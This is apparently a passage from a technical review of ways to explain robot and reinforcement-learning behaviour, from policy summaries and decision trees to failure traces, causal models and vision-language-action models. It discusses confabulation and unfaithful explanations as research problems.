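| Middle of a corridor | 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge of the stairs | 8, 7, −40 | 48 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation, calculates the importance of each state it reaches, and keeps the top five. It cuts a 40-state clip around each one to show what led up to the choice and what followed. All five clips might show the same stairs, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

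*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) instead used the formula in the last column of the table. Its Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some of which overlapped, such as "left" and "up-left", and two of the three agents clearly neglected certain actions. The Q-value of a rarely tried action may be arbitrarily low, so a large gap between the best and worst Q-values may reflect missing experience rather than danger.

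But the second formula would leave out the stairs. The robot has two safe actions there, so the gap is 1 and the edge looks no more important than the corridor. The gap is even smaller when the two safe actions are nearly identical turns away from the edge, because their Q-values will be nearly identical too, however bad the third action is. An owner who watched a video without stairs couldn't tell whether the robot was safe near them or the formula had left the stairs out.

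Neither formula is reliable when the agent is badly trained. Amir and Amir point out that the importance values come from the agent's own Q-values, so a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. If the robot has never learned that stairs are dangerous, its three Q-values at the edge may be similar, and the video will omit the place where the owner most needs to see the robot's behaviour.

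### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of pairs of agents and chose one from each pair to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on.

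In this first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, it had an advantage for all three pairs. The more varied clips of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further in comparing the two weakest agents, whose scores were closest.

People's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. When participants in the first experiment compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

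Huber and colleagues tested whether adding saliency maps would improve such summaries. They trained one agent on the ordinary game score, one on rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Their 134 participants saw either random or selected clips, with or without saliency maps. Among participants who saw no maps, those shown selected clips picked the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for those shown random clips. The group shown selected clips was also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent.

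The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. There was weak evidence ($p = 0.088$) that they helped people describe the agents' strategies when the clips were well chosen, mainly because people noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. For learning how a policy behaves in general, the choice of scenes seems to matter more than marking what the agent attended to in each.

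Even well-chosen scenes may not show how two agents differ. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states they rate as important, so it builds summaries from situations where the two agents disagree.

### Summaries for a physical robot

A robot's motor commands are usually continuous, so there is no short list of Q-values to compare. The earlier summary methods reviewed in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) all relied on discrete actions. The paper's own method selects episodes by measuring how far two agents' behaviour diverges. This suits a buyer choosing between two robots, but not an owner with only one, because the method needs a second agent for comparison.

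*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) assumes no access to the agent's Q-values, so it estimates them from recordings. One group of networks uses all the recordings, and for each candidate summary another group uses only that summary. One of the proposed scores favours the summary whose estimates are closest to those from all the recordings. Such a summary should represent the policy as a whole rather than its extreme moments, so it might contain fewer stairs than a HIGHLIGHTS summary.

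Camera images make it hard for the program to detect whether two scenes are alike. Huber and colleagues compared raw pixels, which works in a game that always draws the maze the same way. In a house, the same stairs look different at noon and at night, so the program might include both views as separate situations. An engineer could avoid this by comparing the robot's positions instead, if the robot records them reliably.

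Other researchers have changed what the viewer receives. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with the expected rewards of each type. *PPS* (2024) describes a program that asks viewers questions to learn how they think the agent behaves, then selects a summary to suit them. *From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces the clips with text. Given a sentence such as "it slows down near stairs", the owner doesn't have to infer the rule, but has no footage to check it against.

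The behaviour of several robots working together is harder to summarise, because the order of events can change from one run to the next. If one kitchen robot washes dishes and another dries them, a single video would show only one of the possible sequences. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Boggess, Kraus and Feng proposed summaries that capture the order of tasks and the cooperation between agents.

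### Training a tree to imitate the network

Viewers can see from clips what the robot does, but they have to guess the rule behind it. A decision tree makes the rule explicit as a series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. For the drinks robot, the first question might be whether the stairs are closer than half a metre. If they are, the robot turns away. If not, the next question might be whether someone is sitting beside the gap.

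Learning a good tree directly by trial and error is difficult, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then a tree that imitates it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works like this:

1. The network controls the agent, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program trains a tree on these examples.
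3. The tree controls the agent. It makes mistakes and gets into states that the network would have avoided. The program records what the network would do in those states and adds the new examples to the old ones.
4. The program trains another tree on all the examples, repeats the process many times and keeps the best tree.

Without the third step, the tree would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. VIPER also gives priority to states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight VIPER gives a state equals the state's importance in HIGHLIGHTS. A recorded example from the edge of the stairs would then be 48 times as likely to enter the training set as one from the corridor.

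Bastani and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, imitation without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as with it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

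The half-cheetah is the closest of these tasks to a physical robot, because it requires continuous commands. The tree scored only 4% below the network, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of deep VIPER trees in general. A person can't work through the rules that led to an action in such a tree, although a computer can always list them. The paper also classes VIPER as a method for discrete actions only, which the half-cheetah result contradicts.

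Camera images are a greater obstacle for trees than continuous commands are. The Pong network took the screen image as input, but its tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another program had extracted. Many newer methods likewise depend on a separate network to find the objects in an image. In the kitchen, a perception model would have to detect the person sitting beside the gap. The tree could then show why the robot turned left, but not why the model detected a person.

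### A tree that describes and a tree that controls

The engineer can leave the network in control and use the tree to describe it, or let the tree control the robot. Only a tree in control is faithful by construction, because the rules the owner reads are the rules that produce the actions. If the network stays in control, a tree that matches its actions in 98% of states may still wrongly predict what the robot does at the stairs.

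Such a mismatch occurred in the simplified Pong game. Bastani and colleagues used a program to check mathematically whether their tree could lose, which is much harder to do for a network. They found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The original network didn't have this fault, so anyone using the tree to describe the network would have wrongly concluded that the network could miss this way too.

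As a controller, though, the tree was easy to repair. The researchers added one rule at the top for the situation that caused the miss, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never lost. All the checks took just under five seconds. An engineer might reasonably accept a slightly worse score for a robot that they can check and repair.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, chose to leave the network in control. Theirs steers a simulated ship into a berth in Trondheim harbour by setting five continuous controls: the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. A tree with a fixed action at each end point, or leaf, would need a great many leaves to cover such controls. In a linear model tree, each leaf contains a formula that adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight. The share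 of a feature $f$ in the output is

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_g |w_g x_g|}$$

where $x_f$ is the value of the feature and $w_f$ its weight. Suppose one leaf of a tree for the drinks robot applies only when a person is nearby, and sets the speed in metres per second to 0.3 times the free distance in metres minus 0.2 times the load in kilograms. With 2 metres free and a load of 1 kilogram, the speed is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The free distance has a share of 75% and the load −25%. The person has no share at all, although their presence selected the formula. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations ignore the path to the leaf and that it probably should count.

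Their trees had 100 to 467 leaves, too many for a person to grasp as a whole, but the trees are fast enough to run alongside the network and explain each action as it happens. The researchers designed one display for developers and another for seafarers, who may have only moments to decide whether to intervene. The seafarer sees four combined influences: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. The developer sees every feature, along with shading wherever the tree's prediction differs from the network's action, which is when the explanation is least reliable.

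A companion paper, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022), concludes that such trees perform close enough to the network, though they don't approximate it optimally. Even if a tree docks the ship about as well as the network, its explanation of a particular turn can be wrong.

### Programs and plain text

A policy can also take the form of a short program, which may combine conditions with calculations. One for the robot's speed $v$ might be

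$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the stairs are closer than } 0.5 \text{ m} \\ 0.3\,d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the free distance ahead. To find such a program, a computer can search through many candidates for one that imitates the network well. Bastani and colleagues mention an early attempt by Verma and colleagues (2018), whose programs did worse than networks even at balancing a pole on a cart. A readable program has the advantage that an engineer can edit it, for example by changing 0.5 to 1 for a home with steep stairs. Some methods learn readable policies without a network to imitate, but people may then have to design the basic actions carefully.

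People don't necessarily prefer the kind of explanation that helps them most. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) found that participants considered text explanations more usable but predicted the agent's behaviour better with a decision tree. A manufacturer that asks customers which format they like might therefore choose the less useful one.

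### Looking for the cause in training

A tree may show that the robot turns away half a metre from the stairs without showing why it learned to do so. Alabdulkarim (2022) describes a robot that receives a negative reward near stairs and so learns to value another route more. The trained policy doesn't record this reason, so the engineer has to look for it in the reward function.

The docking ship shows how such a search can work. Its reward function heavily penalised closeness to obstacles, and the quay counted as an obstacle, so the agent tended to avoid approaching the berth. In response, the engineers added a reward for reducing the distance to the berth.

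The simulator's design can also help explain a policy's habits. Any contact with the harbour was forbidden in the simulator, whereas a real ship may touch the quay gently. If the policy is too cautious in the last few metres, this rule might be the reason. Neither the reward nor the training took account of the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. A captain who knows this has a good reason not to rely on the ship to give way, even without watching any clips.

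These explanations apply equally to policies that use continuous controls or camera images, because they concern what the training rewarded and allowed. They remain guesses until someone changes the suspected reward or rule and retrains the agent, much as Finkelstein and colleagues did with their simulated taxi. Retraining a camera-based policy this way requires a simulator that produces realistic images.

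An engineer can also look for the particular experiences behind a habit, using the kind of method that Milani and colleagues review. The basic calculation compares a policy trained on all the data $D$ with one trained without a group of episodes $G$:

$$\text{influence of } G = Q_{D}(s,a) - Q_{D \setminus G}(s,a)$$

If the Q-value of driving on at the edge of the stairs is −40 with all the data and −5 without the recorded falls, the falls lower it by 35. For a policy that outputs speeds directly, the engineer can compare the speeds instead. Camera recordings help because a person can watch the influential episodes, whereas a list of joint angles would mean little to them.

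The calculation is simplest when the robot learned from a fixed set of recordings. A robot that collects its own data would have behaved differently without an early fall, and so would have had different experiences afterwards. Deleting the fall from the final data doesn't show what those experiences would have been, so the engineer would have to repeat the training from that point. Doing this for every group of episodes would take a great deal of computing time.

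The owner can't run these tests, which require the training data and software, but the manufacturer can. The manufacturer can also check which situations the training never included. If the robot practised only in homes without stairs, the owner would learn more from a warning in the instructions than from any video of the robot in corridors.

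## How can one explanation cover perception, planning and control together?

Suppose the kitchen robot reaches into the pantry for a bottle and closes its gripper on nothing. To find out which part caused the failure, an engineer needs a trace that covers all the parts and a way to test them against each other.

### The trace of a failed grasp

This invented trace gives positions in centimetres from the left end of the shelf:

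| Time | Part | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.00 | Camera | Image 4127 |
| 14:02:10.08 | Perception model | Bottle, score 0.93, at 41.0 cm |
| 14:02:10.10 | Belief | Bottle at 41.0 cm, probability 0.90; gripper empty |
| 14:02:10.35 | Planner | Goal: bottle on counter. Chosen: grasp from the side, 6 s. Rejected: grasp from above, 9 s |
| 14:02:11.20 | Grasping policy | Command: move gripper to 41.0 cm and close |
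| 14:02:12.60 | Joint and force sensors | Gripper at 39.5 cm, fully closed, no contact at any point |
| 14:02:12.70 | Outcome | Grasp failed |
| 14:02:13.10 | Perception model | Bottle, score 0.96, at 43.0 cm (image 4220) |

The trace contains two errors. The perception model first placed the bottle at 41 cm and later, with a clearer view, at 43 cm. The gripper also stopped 1.5 cm short of its commanded position. The gripper can't have pushed the bottle from 41 to 43 cm, because the force sensor recorded no contact, so the bottle was probably at 43 cm all along. The gripper therefore closed 3.5 cm away from the bottle.

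To find the second error, the engineer needed the trace to include both the command and the position the gripper reached. Because the trace also records the rejected alternative, the robot can answer "Why not from above?" without planning again. All the entries also need timestamps from the same clock. If the camera's clock were three seconds behind, the last image would seem to come from before the grasp, and the engineer might conclude that the robot had ignored a better estimate.

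*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for a device that keeps such a trace, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Every record includes both the recorder's time and the robot's, in case the two clocks differ. The draft has fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and decisions with their reasons. But in the records of the robot's operation, only the times and some bookkeeping fields are compulsory, so a manufacturer could follow the draft without recording any decisions. The draft also has no dedicated fields for perception scores, beliefs or rejected plans, although a manufacturer can define its own.

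Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the record to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule. A separate program that answers questions from a copy of the record would avoid the conflict.

### Correcting one part and running the task again

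To find out which of the two errors mattered, the engineer can replace one part's output with the correct one, leave everything else alone and repeat the grasp. Suppose the gripper can hold the bottle only if it closes within 1 cm of the bottle's centre:

| Correction | Commanded position | Position reached | Distance from the bottle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 cm | 39.5 cm | 3.5 cm | Fails |
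| Perception | 43.0 cm | 41.5 cm | 1.5 cm | Fails |
| Control | 41.0 cm | 41.0 cm | 2.0 cm | Fails |
| Both | 43.0 cm | 43.0 cm | 0 cm | Succeeds |

Here neither correction is enough alone. If the gripper could tolerate an error of 1.75 cm, correcting perception would be enough, and if it could tolerate 2.5 cm, either correction would be enough. Which part was responsible therefore depends partly on the gripper's width, even though the gripper is not faulty.

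In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of test to software that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities, a second turns the list into possible captions, and a third ranks them. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one component at a time, fed the corrected output back into the system and had other people judge the new captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 photographs had a satisfactory caption. Correcting the first component improved the results by 18%, the second by 3% and the third by 27%. The system's designers had expected the first component to matter more than the third.

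A correction can also make the result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer, the second component treated a teddy bear with glasses as improbable and produced a caption about a person. Later components may have adapted to the mistakes of earlier ones, so an engineer has to test a correction in the whole system.

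### One hundred failures

Suppose the engineer repeats the test for 100 failed grasps. Correcting perception alone repairs 40 of them, correcting control alone repairs 30, and correcting both repairs 90. The single corrections repair at most 40 + 30 = 70 different failures, so at least 20 of the 90 needed both corrections, and no single component explains them.

The number may be higher, because some failures may belong to both the 40 and the 30. Let $x$ be the number that either correction would repair. If no correction spoils another, every grasp that one correction repairs also succeeds with both, so

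$$\text{failures that need both} = 90 - (40 + 30 - x) = 20 + x$$

Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 30, between 20 and 50 failures need both corrections. With $x = 10$, the 100 failures divide like this:

| What repairs the grasp | Failures |
|---|---|
| Only the perception correction | 30 |
| Only the control correction | 20 |
| Either correction | 10 |
| Both together, but neither alone | 30 |
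| Neither, even together | 10 |

If corrections can spoil each other, as with the teddy bear, the formula no longer gives the exact number, but the minimum of 20 still holds.

The number of failures repaired by perfecting perception or control depends on whether the other has already been perfected. If the manufacturer perfects perception first, it repairs 40 failures, and perfecting control afterwards repairs another 50. In the opposite order, perfecting control repairs 30 and perfecting perception repairs another 60. So it would be a mistake to conclude that perception causes 40% of the failures and control 30%. The last 10 failures may come from the planner, the task model or something outside the robot, such as a bottle stuck to the shelf.

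Before blaming any part, the engineer should also repeat each grasp several times without a correction. A grasp that fails half the time will succeed in about half of the repeats anyway, so one success after a correction proves little.

The method needs parts whose outputs a person can read and correct, which a single network that turns images and instructions into actions may not have. Nushi and colleagues also limit it to systems in which data flow in one direction. In a robot, a corrected position changes the arm's movement, which changes the next camera image. The log doesn't contain this new image, so the engineer has to put the bottle back and use the real robot, or repeat the grasp in a simulator.

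### Causal models of failure

A robot can also run the simulations in advance and learn from them which conditions cause failures. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, did this for a robot that stacks one cube on another. They simulated 20,000 attempts, varying the upper cube's sideways and front-to-back offsets, its drop height, and the colours of both cubes. Because the program chose these values at random, a link between drop height and failure can't be due to a third factor that affected both.

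From these attempts, the program learned a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its direct causes. Both offsets and the height had arrows leading to success, and the colours had none. When a real attempt fails, the program works out an explanation in three steps:

1. It finds the range that each measured value falls into, such as a drop height of 4.5 to 5.9 cm.
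2. It changes one value to a neighbouring range, then tries larger combinations of changes, until the predicted probability of success exceeds 80%.
3. It reports what it had to change.

In one example, a robot dropped a cube from 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off to the side. The network predicted a 58% chance of success. Lowering the drop height by one range raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube one range closer to the centre would also have been enough. The program reports the first sufficient change it tries, so a person told only about the height may not realise that better aim would have worked too.

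Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the network's predictions with 180 real attempts on each of two robots. Agreement between predicted and observed success rates was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other, and 72% in a second task, dropping a ball into a container. These figures measure how well the simulation matches reality, not how often the explanations were correct. The mismatch was largest for high drops, where real cubes fell off sooner than simulated ones. Agreement between the two robots' success rates was 85%, which suggests that one model can serve different robots doing the same task.

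A follow-up by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), uses the network before the robot acts. If the network predicts a failure, the robot looks for the closest alternative that should succeed. The method also handles stacks of three cubes, where an earlier placement can affect a later one.

The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) arranges such work on a "ladder of causation" whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. It places the cube-stacking network on the second rung because the network predicts the effects of actions. Correcting one part of a robot after a failure belongs on the third, since it requires working out what would have happened in a particular past case.

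The review also describes how a robot might use an internal simulator to test possible causes of a failure. In its example, a robot carrying an object hits an undetected pothole, and the object falls over. The simulator has been running alongside the robot, and its predictions now differ from the motion sensor and camera readings. The robot lists possible causes, simulates the last few moments again with each one, varies details such as the pothole's depth, and keeps the cause whose simulated readings best match the recorded ones. This is a proposal with an imagined example, so it doesn't show how often the robot would find the right cause.

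### REFLECT: summaries in layers

An engineer may not want to read thousands of log entries to find the moment when something went wrong. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, have a program condense the robot's sensor data into three layers and pass the relevant parts to a large language model, GPT-4:

- **Sensor summary.** For each camera image, it lists the objects that matter to the task, their states and their positions relative to each other, such as "pot inside sink". Another model labels sounds.
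- **Event summary.** It keeps the moments when this list changes, a sound begins or ends, or the robot finishes a step, and describes them in text with the time.
- **Subgoal summary.** It keeps only the situation at the end of each step of the plan.

The language model begins with the subgoal summary and checks whether each step achieved its aim. At the first failure, it receives the events up to that point and has to explain the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

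In one simulated task, the robot had to boil water. At 00:44 it tried to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The event summary included the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so REFLECT could explain that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove. Without the sound, or with sound timed by a different clock, an engineer might have looked for the fault at the stove. In a planning failure from the same kind of task, the robot put the pot on one burner and turned on another.

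Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, and human judges decided whether the explanations were correct and informative:

| | Execution failures | Planning failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Real world | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Real world, without sound | 50.0% | 78.6% |

In simulation, REFLECT received the true labels and states of all objects, so those results show what it could do with perfect perception. Perception errors lowered the results in the real-world tests, which were also small (68.8% corresponds to 11 of 16 failures). A person produced these failures by controlling the arm remotely and imitating a robot's mistakes, so they did not come from a learned policy or a faulty planner.

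In simulation, REFLECT's explanations also helped a language model write plans to correct failures. The new plans succeeded in 79.1% of execution failures, compared with 41.9% without an explanation. This supports the accuracy of the explanations, although a plan can work even if the stated cause is wrong, as the 41.9% success rate without explanations suggests.

The summary lacks detailed information about forces and joint movements, and Liu and colleagues report that REFLECT is less effective for failures of low-level control. If REFLECT received only a description of the failed grasp in the pantry, its explanation could include the fact that the gripper was empty, but not that the gripper had stopped 1.5 cm short.

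Later researchers have used REFLECT as a baseline. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) compares its summaries of a robot's experience against REFLECT, but without sound, because the robot had no microphone. REFLECT's accuracy on real execution failures fell by almost 20 percentage points without sound, so this comparison may put it at a disadvantage.

### From the task to the motion

Answering some questions about a robot's behavior requires both its task planner and its motion planner, the program that computes a path for the arm. Suppose the robot moves a milk carton before it puts a cup in the refrigerator, and its owner asks why. The robot can use the task planner to answer that the cup would not go in otherwise. If the owner then asks why the cup would not go in, the answer has to come from the motion planner.

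A motion planner looks for a series of positions and joint angles that leads to the target without collisions. Some planners try random positions and connect the workable ones until they reach the target, while others start with a rough path and improve it step by step. Most return either a path or a failure message with no explanation. To explain a failure, the robot can remove the carton from its model of the scene and run the planner again. If the planner now finds a path, the robot can connect the two levels by explaining that it moved the milk because the carton blocked its arm on the way to the shelf.

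This answer could still be wrong, because a planner that tries random positions may have run out of time before finding a path around the carton. The robot should therefore also plan again with the carton in place and more time. If it then finds a path, the accurate explanation is that it didn't find a way around the carton quickly enough the first time.

In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked 29 people with motion planning experience how they explain a planner's output. Many would solve the problem again with a constraint relaxed or removed, which resembles correcting one component and repeating the task. Participants also suggested rerunning the planner unchanged to see whether the result was due to chance.

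When the researchers asked about typical reasons for failures, the experts mostly named features of the method, such as too little computing time or a badly chosen setting. When asked which explanations would be useful, they more often named features of the problem, such as a cluttered scene or an object that was too far away. So even other programmers may not want the explanation that comes most easily to a programmer.

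The experts then criticised four sample explanations:

| Explanation | Criticism |
|---|---|
| With more than 30 seconds of computing time, the planner would have found the other path | Computing time is a symptom; the planner should explain why that path is hard to find |
| The chosen path costs less | It should also mention the trade-off, for example that turning the base is cheaper than moving it |
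| The limits on speed, target position and collisions conflict; without the speed limit and with the target 15 cm away from its original place, a path exists | It should explain why they conflict |
| The planner started from a poor first guess | The planner should simply try other guesses |

Seven of the experts in Brandão and colleagues' study wanted explanations that suggest what to change, such as moving an object 2 cm closer. The study included only specialists, all but one at universities, so household users may want different explanations. They can move the milk if advised to, but they probably can't change the planner's initial guess.

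### Questions to the log

A trace is useful to the owner only if they can question it in ordinary words. Before large language models were common, Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, let people ask CoBot, a robot that runs errands in an office building, about its past tasks. Their program turns a question into an operation, such as finding the largest value, and a set of filters, such as "deliveries in the last three days". It runs these on the robot's log and puts the result into a fixed sentence. If it doesn't recognize an expression, it asks the person for the meaning and stores the answer. By the end of a test with 133 questions, it could handle at least five out of every seven without an error or a request for help.

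Perera and Veloso also proposed checkable answers, which include enough detail for the person to verify them. When asked about its shortest task, the robot would reply that it took 42 seconds and add when it left one office, passed a second and arrived at a third. Such detail reveals an error in one of their own examples, which reports that 14 escort tasks took 2,163 seconds in total and 145.50 seconds on average. Dividing the total by 14 gives 154.50, so two digits of the average are swapped, which nobody could have noticed from the average alone.

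Such a check can reveal an inconsistent answer but not an error in the log itself. The program also deals only with facts such as times and distances, and can't explain why the robot did something.

Language models can handle more varied questions. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, by Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, describes a system for accident investigators that stores a robot's log as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The system matches the words in a question to entries in the graph and gives the connected facts to a language model, which writes the answer. It also keeps track of the conversation. In an imagined case, an investigator asks about the hour in which a robot arm injured someone, then asks whether the robot detected anyone in its workspace. The investigator learns that a person entered at 10:29 and that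 the arm registered unusual forces at 10:34.

Retrieval reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of confabulation, in which a language model makes up a plausible answer. For example, the trace has no entry about moisture, but if the owner asks whether the bottle in the pantry was wet, a language model may still reply that it slipped because it was wet, a common reason for dropping things. This reply contradicts the trace, which shows that the gripper never touched the bottle. A program could require the language model to cite an entry for every claim, but the model might cite a real entry that doesn't support the claim. Kunze and colleagues also consider it difficult to guarantee that a language model reasons properly from the facts it receives, and they list faithfulness as an open problem.

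The robot also has to distinguish between the reasons evidence might be missing. "Nobody came in" is justified only if a sensor covered the door for the whole period. If no sensor did, the robot should say that it doesn't know, and if it has deleted the entries, it should say that too. One of CoBot's operations returns "false" whenever no entry matches the question. A program that turned every "false" into "no" would deny events that the robot could not have detected.

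Kunze and colleagues present a design but do not measure its accuracy. In 2026, the wheelchair robot of Besch and colleagues and the planning assistant of Fouilhé and colleagues each scored just over 90% in one test. Neither score measures how often the system confabulates, and both systems worked mainly from a current model of the task rather than a long record of past events.

### Missing causes, full disks and sealed parts

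Every method of finding a cause can find only the causes somebody has included. In the cube-stacking work, the designer chooses the network's variables, and none represents a person bumping the table. If a bump makes the cube fall, the published search might wrongly identify the drop height as the cause, because it looks only at other settings and doesn't check whether the failed attempt had already been likely to succeed. The robot could avoid this mistake by reporting an unexplained failure whenever its model had predicted success. The cause would still be unknown unless a camera or force sensor had recorded something that an engineer could interpret later.

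Storage limits how much data is available for such a search. CoBot's modules exchange messages on more than 50 channels 60 times a second, or at least 10.8 million messages an hour. Video needs far more space. If a household robot stores 30 images a second at 200 kilobytes each, it fills a terabyte in about 46 hours. The recorder that Winfield and colleagues propose overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, so if an owner asks on Friday about a plate broken on Monday, the relevant data may be gone. Safety data that a manufacturer must keep by law would need separate storage.

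The robot could keep summaries instead, but a summary may omit a fact that a later question depends on. When Liu and colleagues let a language model write the summary from the sensor data, the share of correct explanations for simulated execution failures fell from 88.4% to 55.8%. One summary included the robot's failure to pick up an egg but left out the reason, that the refrigerator was closed. As a compromise, the robot could keep full data for the minute before each detected failure and summaries for the rest, but this wouldn't help with failures that nobody notices at the time.

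A simulator used to repeat failures has to reproduce the details that determine whether the robot succeeds. In the pantry, a difference of less than a centimetre in the gripper's tolerance changed which component seemed responsible. An engineer could therefore blame the wrong component if the simulator models friction or the shape of the gripper's fingers slightly wrong. The engineer can test the simulator by first rerunning the original attempt in it without any corrections. If the simulated robot picks up the bottle, the simulator's results for the corrections are weak evidence about the real robot.

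Robots often contain parts from several companies, and a supplier may allow access only to its component's final output. The kitchen robot's manufacturer could still find that perception was at fault by replacing a wrong position with the right one, but it would need the supplier's help to find out why perception failed. The parts may also measure positions from different points or use different names for the same object. According to Marfil and colleagues, experts typically write the connections between a planner's symbols and the robot's low-level software by hand for each combination of robot and planner. A new component can also require changes to the explanation software. In the Tempe crash, Uber's driving system had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, so a trace from either company's system alone would have given investigators an incomplete account.

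## What changes when a single network turns images and instructions into actions?

The engineer in the pantry could locate the fault because each part of the robot had an output that a person could read and correct. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is instead a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. If the kitchen robot ran on one, its trace would contain the request for a cold drink, the images and the motor commands, but no label, belief or plan in between.

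### From instruction to movement

Engineers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and training it to imitate recordings of expert robot control. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. Both first turn the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings into a list of vectors, which each layer of the network then updates.

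The designs differ in how they turn the vectors into commands. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce commands one token at a time, as a language model produces text. Engineers usually reassign some rarely used tokens to stand for movements, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. In π0 and π0.5, a second part called the action expert reads the vectors and generates a continuous trajectory. These vectors are a large set of numbers that a person could not read as a plan.

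A VLA plans only a moment ahead. DeepThinkVLA, the subject of two experiments described below, outputs ten steps at a time. Each step is seven numbers: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Then the model takes in new images and starts again.

### Which explanations still apply

| Explanation | With a VLA |
|---|---|
| Causal links, alternative plans, model reconciliation | No task model to work from |
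| Reward bars, clips chosen by Q-value | Usually no Q-values, because the model learned by imitation |
| Saliency maps, edited images | Still possible; the engineer measures the change in the commands |
| Search for influential training episodes | Still possible, with recorded demonstrations in place of practice runs |
| Correcting one part's output | Only if the model writes readable text on the way, or the engineer changes its internal values |

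Some developers add reinforcement learning after imitation learning, but the reward may only measure how closely a car follows the route an expert drove. Such a reward wouldn't explain why the car changed lanes.

Unlike most classifiers, a VLA also takes an instruction, and an engineer can test the instruction's influence by changing it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did this with five VLAs, mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the LIBERO-Object group, where each scene goes with a single task, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded in 100% of episodes with the right instruction and 96% with none. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, removing the instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. π0.5 depended on the instruction more, but when the researchers told it *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30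 episodes.

When a single network turns images and instructions into actions, even the simplest explanation can be false. If an owner asks for a drink and then asks why the robot fetched it, the robot might answer "because you asked me to." That would be false if the robot fetches a drink whenever it sees an empty glass on the table.

### Models that write before they act

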